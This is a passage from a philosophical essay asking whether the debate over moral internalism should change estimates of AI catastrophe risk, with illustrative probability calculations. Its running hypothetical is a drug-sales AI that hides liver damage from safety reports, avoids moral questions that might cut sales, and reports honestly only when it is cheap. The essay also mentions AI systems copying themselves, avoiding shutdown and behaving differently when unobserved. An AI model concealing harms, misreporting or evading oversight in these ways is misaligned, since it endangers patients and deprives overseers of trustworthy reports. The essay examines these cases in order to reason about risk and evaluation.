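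*Absolutist AI* (2023) considers a similar danger from future beings that could turn resources into wellbeing much more efficiently than we can. A system trained to maximize wellbeing might think it a great improvement to replace us with them. One possible safeguard is an absolute prohibition, such as one on causing human extinction, which no amount of wellbeing could outweigh. The paper compares this with how we treat elected officials, whom we don't allow to do whatever they expect to have the best results. An absolute prohibition would also deal with the problem of weights, because a system absolutely forbidden to falsify a safety report wouldn't do it for any number of sales. But the prohibition would have to cover every act we wanted to rule out.

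### Could the system fail to raise the moral question?

Suppose the drug system correctly judges that it ought to report every case of liver damage it finds, and suppose no number of sales could outweigh its motive to do so. The system also sets the length of trials, and it ends them after six weeks because short trials are cheap. It never considers whether this is fair to patients. The liver damage usually appears in the tenth week. Since the system has made no moral judgment about the length of the trials, internalism doesn't imply that it has any motive to extend them.

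People have gaps of this kind. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that Huck agrees to keep Jim's escape secret in chapter 8, but his conscience doesn't trouble him about it until chapter 16. Clarke attributes this to the different facts on Huck's mind. In chapter 8, once Huck has promised not to tell anyone, Jim explains that Miss Watson was planning to sell him down the river, away from his wife and children, and Huck disapproves of separating families. By chapter 16, Jim is talking about his coming freedom and a plan to have his children stolen out of slavery if their owner won't sell them, and Huck is now thinking about the owner's property.

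After he deceives the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. Later, when Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer turn the rescue into an adventure story. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and they fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. It never occurs to Huck that any of this is wrong. Clarke uses these chapters against Bennett, who thought that we could use our sympathies to check our principles. Huck's sympathy doesn't protect Jim here, and Clarke concludes that people need to deliberate consciously about morality to overcome the bad assumptions they grew up with.

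A superintelligence would be much less likely than Huck to overlook a relevant fact, but it might have a reason to avoid thinking about some of the facts it had noticed. If the drug system suspected that an inquiry into short trials would leave it with a new motive that reduced sales, its interest in sales would give it a reason not to start. Some managers avoid asking how a supplier keeps its prices so low for much the same reason. An internalist could answer that a system that foresees its own moral judgment has in effect already made it. That is plausible if the system is sure what it would conclude, but less so if it only suspects.

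### Does a good machine need to make moral judgments?

None of these problems shows that we would be better off with machines that made no moral judgments. Sparks argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes moral judgments of its own. He begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, his drink and his daughter. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the story to illustrate how a machine that achieves a fixed objective can cause a disaster. For example, a machine told to cure cancer might give everybody tumours so it could run more experiments.

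Russell proposes building machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences, which they start out uncertain about and learn by watching what people do. Sparks thinks this is promising but incomplete, because people's preferences can be terrible. Whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or gender, and today we collectively prefer to treat animals in horrific ways. Russell expects a machine to give less weight to a wish to see others suffer, since it conflicts with what those others want. Sparks replies that evil preferences should count for nothing, even if everyone shares them. A machine therefore has to be able to judge whether satisfying a preference would be good, and to act on that judgment.

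In the drug case, Russell's machine might do well without this ability, because the patients' wish to know about the liver damage would count against the directors' wish to hide it. Sparks's argument is more convincing when no one gives much weight to the victims' preferences, as with animals. It also applies only to machines that work across a wide range of tasks. In chess, a good move is one that makes winning more likely, so a chess program doesn't need any broader idea of what is good.

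Sparks claims that moral judgment is necessary for a good general-purpose machine, but he doesn't claim that it is enough. He says there is "no guarantee that when you make moral judgments you get it right." Similarly, a doctor can't treat most patients well without examining them, but she can examine a patient carefully and still make the wrong diagnosis.

Sparks also accepts that such a machine would have some freedom from the goals we gave it, and that some people would find this problematic. They have a point, because a machine that could reject our worst preferences could also reject our reasonable ones by mistake. He does not know how to build such a machine, either. If someone did build one and put it in charge of the medicine, it could question the length of its trials, but might not do so until after the tenth week.

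## Should anyone's estimate of AI risk depend on the internalism debate?

Philosophers may argue about internalism for another century, but people who worry about AI need to wait for the result only if internalism is a crux for them. Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, in *Crux*, define a crux for a belief as a second belief where changing your mind about the second would also change your mind a lot about the first. If Leila believes it is raining because she feels water falling on her, one of her cruxes is that the water comes from the sky. She would change her mind if she noticed a gardener on the roof with a hose.

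Internalism is a crux for an estimate of AI risk if switching from externalism to internalism changes the estimate while the evidence about machines, such as how developers train them and how they behave, stays fixed. This test should not also fix the probability that a machine has moral motivation (M), because then the estimate could hardly change, which would be unfair to the optimist. Decisions should be checked separately, because an estimate can change by too little to affect what anyone does.

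### How much would the estimate change?

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if externalism is true. If internalism is true, the risk is lower only if three further things are true as well:

- High capability requires a moral state that motivates (5 percent).
- If it does, the moral motive prevails over the system's other motives (50 percent).
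- If the motive prevails, its content is right, and acting on it is good for us (50 percent).

The chance that all three are true is small:

> 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

If there is no catastrophe whenever all three are true, internalism removes 1.25 percent of the risk:

> 10% × (1 − 0.0125) = 9.875%

Out of 8,000 equally likely futures, 800 would contain a catastrophe if externalism is true and 790 if internalism is true. A proof of either view would change most people's estimates by less than that difference, because hardly anyone is certain of either view now. Someone who gives each view a 50 percent chance would estimate the risk of catastrophe at 9.9375 percent, and a proof of internalism would lower her estimate by about a sixteenth of a percentage point.

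A difference this small could affect few decisions. If the catastrophe would cost the drug company a billion dollars, a precaution that prevented it would be worth up to $100 million on the externalist's estimate and up to $98.75 million on the internalist's. The company's choice would depend on internalism only if the precaution's price fell between those amounts.

The optimist may think that 5 percent is far too low for the first condition. If we raise it to 80 percent, the chance that all three conditions are true becomes 20 percent, and the risk falls to 8 percent. This improvement comes from entanglement, which an externalist can accept too. The original comparison favoured the optimist by letting entanglement lower the risk only if internalism was true. If both sides hold the same view of how capable minds develop, they get the same results.

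| Chance that high capability brings a moral motive | Risk according to an internalist | Risk according to an externalist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 9.875 percent | 9.875 percent |
| 80 percent | 8 percent | 8 percent |

The optimist has a better reply. High capability may require moral judgment (J), and we need internalism to get from the judgment to the motive. Suppose the chance of this requirement is 80 percent, and what an externalist calls moral judgment motivates only one capable machine in ten. The externalist would then put the chance of a moral motive at 8 percent and the risk at 9.8 percent. The internalist would put the risk at 8 percent if she could keep the 80 percent figure, but she has to account for the same machines. If nine out of ten machines with accurate and articulate moral opinions are unmoved, she can't count those nine as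 making moral judgments. She therefore has to cut her 80 percent to 8 percent, which raises her estimate of the risk to 9.8 percent as well.

These percentages look more precise than anyone's knowledge of the subject. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends distinguishing ignorance from randomness. If you've seen a star on one side of a die but haven't seen three of the other sides, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Similarly, someone with no idea whether capability requires a moral motive could let the first figure run from 0 to 100 percent, which would put the risk between 7.5 and 10 percent. An internalist and an externalist who were equally ignorant would have the same range.

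### Is internalism evidence that clear thinking leads to morality?

Internalism might still matter as evidence for rationalism, the view that any agent who reasons clearly enough will see what it ought to do and be moved to do it. Myers and Everett mention Socrates, who argued that nobody knowingly does wrong, and Kant, who grounded moral agency in rationality. If rationalism is true, a superintelligence that reasoned clearly would have moral motives, whatever goal its designers gave it. Rationalists tend to be internalists of some kind, so someone who became convinced of internalism should probably take rationalism more seriously.

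Suppose that rationalism is true in ten of 100 equally likely possibilities, and that internalism is true in all ten of those and in 36 of the other 90. Learning that internalism is true leaves 46 possibilities, which raises the probability of rationalism from 10 percent to about 22 percent. If rationalism guaranteed that every capable machine had a moral motive, and that motive had a 50 percent chance of prevailing and a 50 percent chance of being right, a 10 percent estimate of AI risk would fall to about 9.5 percent. An externalist's estimate would stay at 10 percent, because rationalism is false in every possibility where internalism is false.

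This effect changes the risk itself, not just how it is described, and is about four times as large as the earlier one. It also relies on generous assumptions. Many rationalists accept only a weaker form of internalism that covers only rational people, and a machine could be highly capable without being rational in the way they require.

Some of the other 36 possibilities would also make the optimist less hopeful. Some philosophers use internalism to argue that there are no moral truths, so a person who becomes convinced of internalism should also take that view more seriously. If that view is correct, a superintelligence has no moral truths to discover, and anyone who was counting on such a discovery should worry more. The two effects on the optimist's hope are opposed, and internalism alone doesn't determine which is larger.

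Examining the arguments for rationalism directly would be more useful. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument, which A. Kornai later proposed as a starting point for work on AI morality. In outline, Gewirth argues that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so it must claim a right to them. Its only basis for the claim is that it is an agent, so consistency requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. If the argument works, the drug system contradicts itself when it conceals a danger to patients.

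Gewirth's argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to claiming a right to it. The drug system needs electricity and will take steps to keep its supply, but it doesn't have to think that anyone would wrong it by cutting the power. If it claims no rights, consistency doesn't require it to grant any to others. If the argument were repaired to cover every capable planner, accepting it would change the minds of most people who worry about AI. They could accept it without first deciding whether every moral judgment motivates.

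### Would internalism change what evaluators should accept?

Companies and governments increasingly want to know what values an AI system has, and internalism may seem to affect what they should count as evidence. Suppose the drug company asks two evaluators to certify that its system values honesty. The system writes very well about honesty, but in simulated trials it reports liver damage only when leaving it out would hurt sales. An externalist might certify that the system judges honesty to be morally required and note separately that this judgment has no effect on it, while an internalist would refuse to certify that it makes that judgment.

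The internalist's standard seems safer, since no system could get her certificate by talking well. But a less careful internalist might decide from the system's essays that it makes moral judgments, infer that it must have some moral motivation, and cancel the simulated trials. Relying on internalism would then have increased the risk to patients, even if internalism is true, because she used it in place of evidence she needed.

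The company could avoid the problem by asking both evaluators to report how accurately the system forecasts moral opinion, what it did in the trials, and how its conduct changed as the disadvantages of honesty grew. A hospital could learn what it needs to know from these results without the evaluators using the word "judgment". The evaluators could disagree about whether the system values honesty and still give the same advice about whether to use it.

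Lu also tries to give criteria that both internalists and externalists can accept, and argues that requiring an AI to intend to do right doesn't presuppose internalism. An externalist can accept that an AI has committed itself to a course of action on the basis of its moral judgments, while denying that those judgments motivate it by themselves.

Lu would attribute such intentions to an AI when they are part of the best explanation of its behaviour, and illustrates this with two game-playing machines. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers explained its success by its brute-force search and the rules people had given it for evaluating positions. AlphaGo later discovered Go strategies that professional players began to study, so crediting it with insight seemed more natural. Lu suggests that we might similarly credit an AI with its own ethics if it developed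 moral principles that its designers hadn't supplied, applied them to new cases and influenced human moral thinking.

The comparison with AlphaGo works better for moral knowledge than for moral motivation. AlphaGo used its discoveries to win. The drug system might discover a moral principle that philosophers found illuminating and use it to predict which lawsuits the company would lose. Novel moral ideas would be strong evidence of predictive moral knowledge (K), but evaluators would still need to find out what the system would use them for.

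### Is an unmoved AI a judge, an adviser or a responsible agent?

A strong internalist has to deny that an unmoved system is a moral judge, but the system might still be a good moral adviser, just as a doctor who smokes can give excellent advice about smoking. A patient might ask the drug system whether to tell her children about a diagnosis, and get a wise and tactful answer because sales don't depend on it. She shouldn't rely on the system when its answer could affect sales, as it could if she asks whether to stop taking the medicine. This reason for caution holds even if, as an internalist may say, the system only predicts what a good adviser would tell her.

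People often blame someone more for knowingly doing wrong than for failing to see that an act was wrong, so internalism might make the drug system seem less blameworthy for hiding the liver damage. An internalist could still blame the system for being completely indifferent to the patients, if a machine can deserve blame at all.

Lu says that whether an AI is a moral agent, or has rights, depends on further moral theories. Some future systems may be responsible for what they do if responsibility requires only the ability to reflect on one's principles and revise them, but perhaps none will be if it also requires a felt sense of freedom. Rights may depend on whether a system can want things, and moral standing may depend on whether it can suffer. So a proof of internalism would leave most of these questions open.

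The answers could affect risk indirectly. If a court blamed the system instead of the company, the company would have less reason to test its next system. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the company pay for the harm whichever one the court blamed, and they wouldn't need a theory of moral judgment to do it.

A label can also affect how much people trust a system. In Myers and Everett's experiments, ratings of an agent's moral motivation predicted participants' trust in it better than ratings of its moral competence did. If people hear an AI called "a moral judge" and think this means it cares about them, they may check its work less carefully. Myers and Everett worry that policymakers could make the same mistake. This risk comes from what people believe about internalism and machines, so it would exist whether or not internalism was true.

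### Can we estimate the risk without settling metaethics?

Armstrong thinks some people's estimates of AI risk should depend on the debate. In an earlier online version of his paper, he says he is arguing against the instinctive response that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. He would consider the paper a success if it made people who respond this way argue for their view instead of treating it as the default.

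He sets moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about both what it means and whether it is true, and nobody can currently settle those disputes by experiment. Instead, he asks what motivations we could code into an AI. We don't expect a cruise missile's trigger to prevent an explosion because it would kill people, and he wonders whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

In one of his arguments, Armstrong imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the likely results of different decisions. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to another system, about as intelligent as an average person, whose only goal is to sell a medicine. The second system asks the Oracle how many sales it would make if the report on the medicine mentioned liver damage, and how many if it didn't, then chooses whichever option sells more. Together, the two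 systems form a superintelligence with the goal of selling the medicine. Anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must therefore think that nobody could build the Oracle.

A believer in entanglement might answer that a superintelligent Oracle would realize what the questions were for and refuse to help. But she would have to claim that every Oracle would do this, including those whose builders had tried hard to prevent it. Armstrong makes a similar point about designers with immoral goals. If they suspected that greater intelligence would make their machine moral, they would use every trick they knew to prevent it, and every attempt would have to fail. Internalism doesn't imply any of these claims about what engineers can do.

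Armstrong accepts that his arguments don't prove the orthogonality thesis for machines we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He also expects real developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, so he sees the thesis mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. An optimist could accept the warning and still expect most developers to succeed in giving their machines good goals. Armstrong's method keeps metaethics out of the argument, but it doesn't produce an estimate of the risk.

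Danaher is more sympathetic to the idea that moral beliefs motivate. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, he says he may be inclined to accept one version of it, and that a committed moral realist would expect true moral beliefs to overwhelm an agent's other goals. But he thinks there are decent objections to both internalism and realism. Given those objections and the high stakes, he advises us to proceed, for the time being, "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true.

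Someone can follow this advice without changing her estimate. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that a superintelligence would be moral. Precautions would mean a certain loss of 1 unit, and without them an immoral superintelligence would do 100 units of damage. Her expected loss from skipping the precautions is 10 units, so she should take them. Skipping them would make sense only if she were more than 99 percent sure that the machine would be moral, and the philosophical case for internalism is far too weak to justify that much confidence.

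The advice is weaker when precautions have large downsides. If taking them means losing 20 units of value, perhaps because they delay useful medicines, she should skip them if she is 90 percent sure but take them if she is only 70 percent sure. Her decision could then depend on internalism if it changed her confidence that much. Based on the earlier calculations, it probably shouldn't change her confidence that much unless she already thinks moral knowledge and moral motivation are closely connected in machines.

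*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* similarly recommends that designers assume moral scepticism, because this makes them less likely to conclude wrongly that an AI is aligned. If moral realism is true, designers who assume scepticism may take a much less direct route to a well-behaved AI than they could have. The paper considers this an acceptable drawback, and adds that an AI needn't follow the moral facts if they conflict with what humans prefer.

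Other writers think that metaethics should make a large difference. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals. *Implications of moral realism on AI safety* defines realism so that some goals are correct, and expects a perfectly rational agent to pursue only those. Both conclusions are reasonable if moral truths would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind in this way. But that assumption is rationalism, or something like Häggström's Tall Order, and strong internalism is a much weaker claim.

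People who accept that moral beliefs motivate still disagree about how much this would help. Bostrom suggests that other desires might override a moral belief. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post about his book, one commenter says this amounts to supposing that Hume's theory of motivation is false but close enough to true that it doesn't matter. Danaher's committed realist would expect the moral belief to win, and so in the original example would raise the chance that the moral motive prevails from 50 to 100 percent, reducing the risk to 9.75 percent. The commenter would put that chance near zero, leaving the risk near 10 percent.

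Doubting orthogonality doesn't have to make people complacent either. One essayist questions the thesis in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* but is still "very worried" about AI. Häggström leaves open whether moral realism is true and concludes that the argument for existential risk is very much worth taking seriously.

Bayesian Investor's *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025) gives a rough idea of how far entanglement might lower a very pessimistic estimate. The blogger considers whether intelligent minds tend to extend their moral concern to more and more beings, and thinks uncertainty about this is probably enough to bring a sensible person's estimate of doom below 90 percent, though a fall to 50 percent would be harder to justify. The blogger's main evidence against automatic moral progress is that psychopaths can apparently empathize but usually choose not to, a claim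 taken from an AI search engine's summary of expert opinion. That is thin support, but the blogger is at least asking how minds behave, and the answer could change an estimate.

### Which questions would change an estimate more?

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to look for the main sources of their disagreement. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events), and eleven were experts concerned about AI. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the typical sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, and the typical concerned participant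 put it at 20 percent.

Internalism couldn't explain a gap of that size. Even if high capability certainly required a motivating moral state, the concerned group's estimate would fall only from 20 to 15 percent, given the other two figures in the original example. The sceptics' estimate would still be more than a hundred times lower.

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether an organization that tests AI models, such as METR, would conclude by 2030 that an AI had dangerous capabilities like copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. The concerned group also cared about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics about demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

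The two groups' disagreements about the longer term were over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. None was about internalism. This is only weak evidence that internalism doesn't matter, because the participants were looking mainly for questions that would be answered by 2030, and nobody expects philosophers to settle internalism by then. But the question of how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals is close to the one the optimist hoped internalism would answer.

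What training instils in a system, and whether it lasts, bears directly on that question. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the risk is 4 percent if safety training produces lasting concern for people, and 16 percent if it produces good behaviour that later disappears. Someone who thinks these outcomes equally likely should put the risk at 10 percent. Learning which is true would move her estimate up or down by six percentage points, nearly a hundred times as much as learning whether internalism is true.

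In experiments so far, training a model in moral advice improved its conduct on a few tests, but those tests couldn't show whether the improvement would last. The drug company could learn more by training its system to report side effects, then training it further to increase sales, and checking whether it still reported side effects honestly. It could repeat the check with medicines unlike any in the training data, with much more money at stake, and in conditions where the system had good reason to think nobody would read the trial results. If the reports became less honest, the company should keep people in charge of them, whatever it thought about moral judgment.
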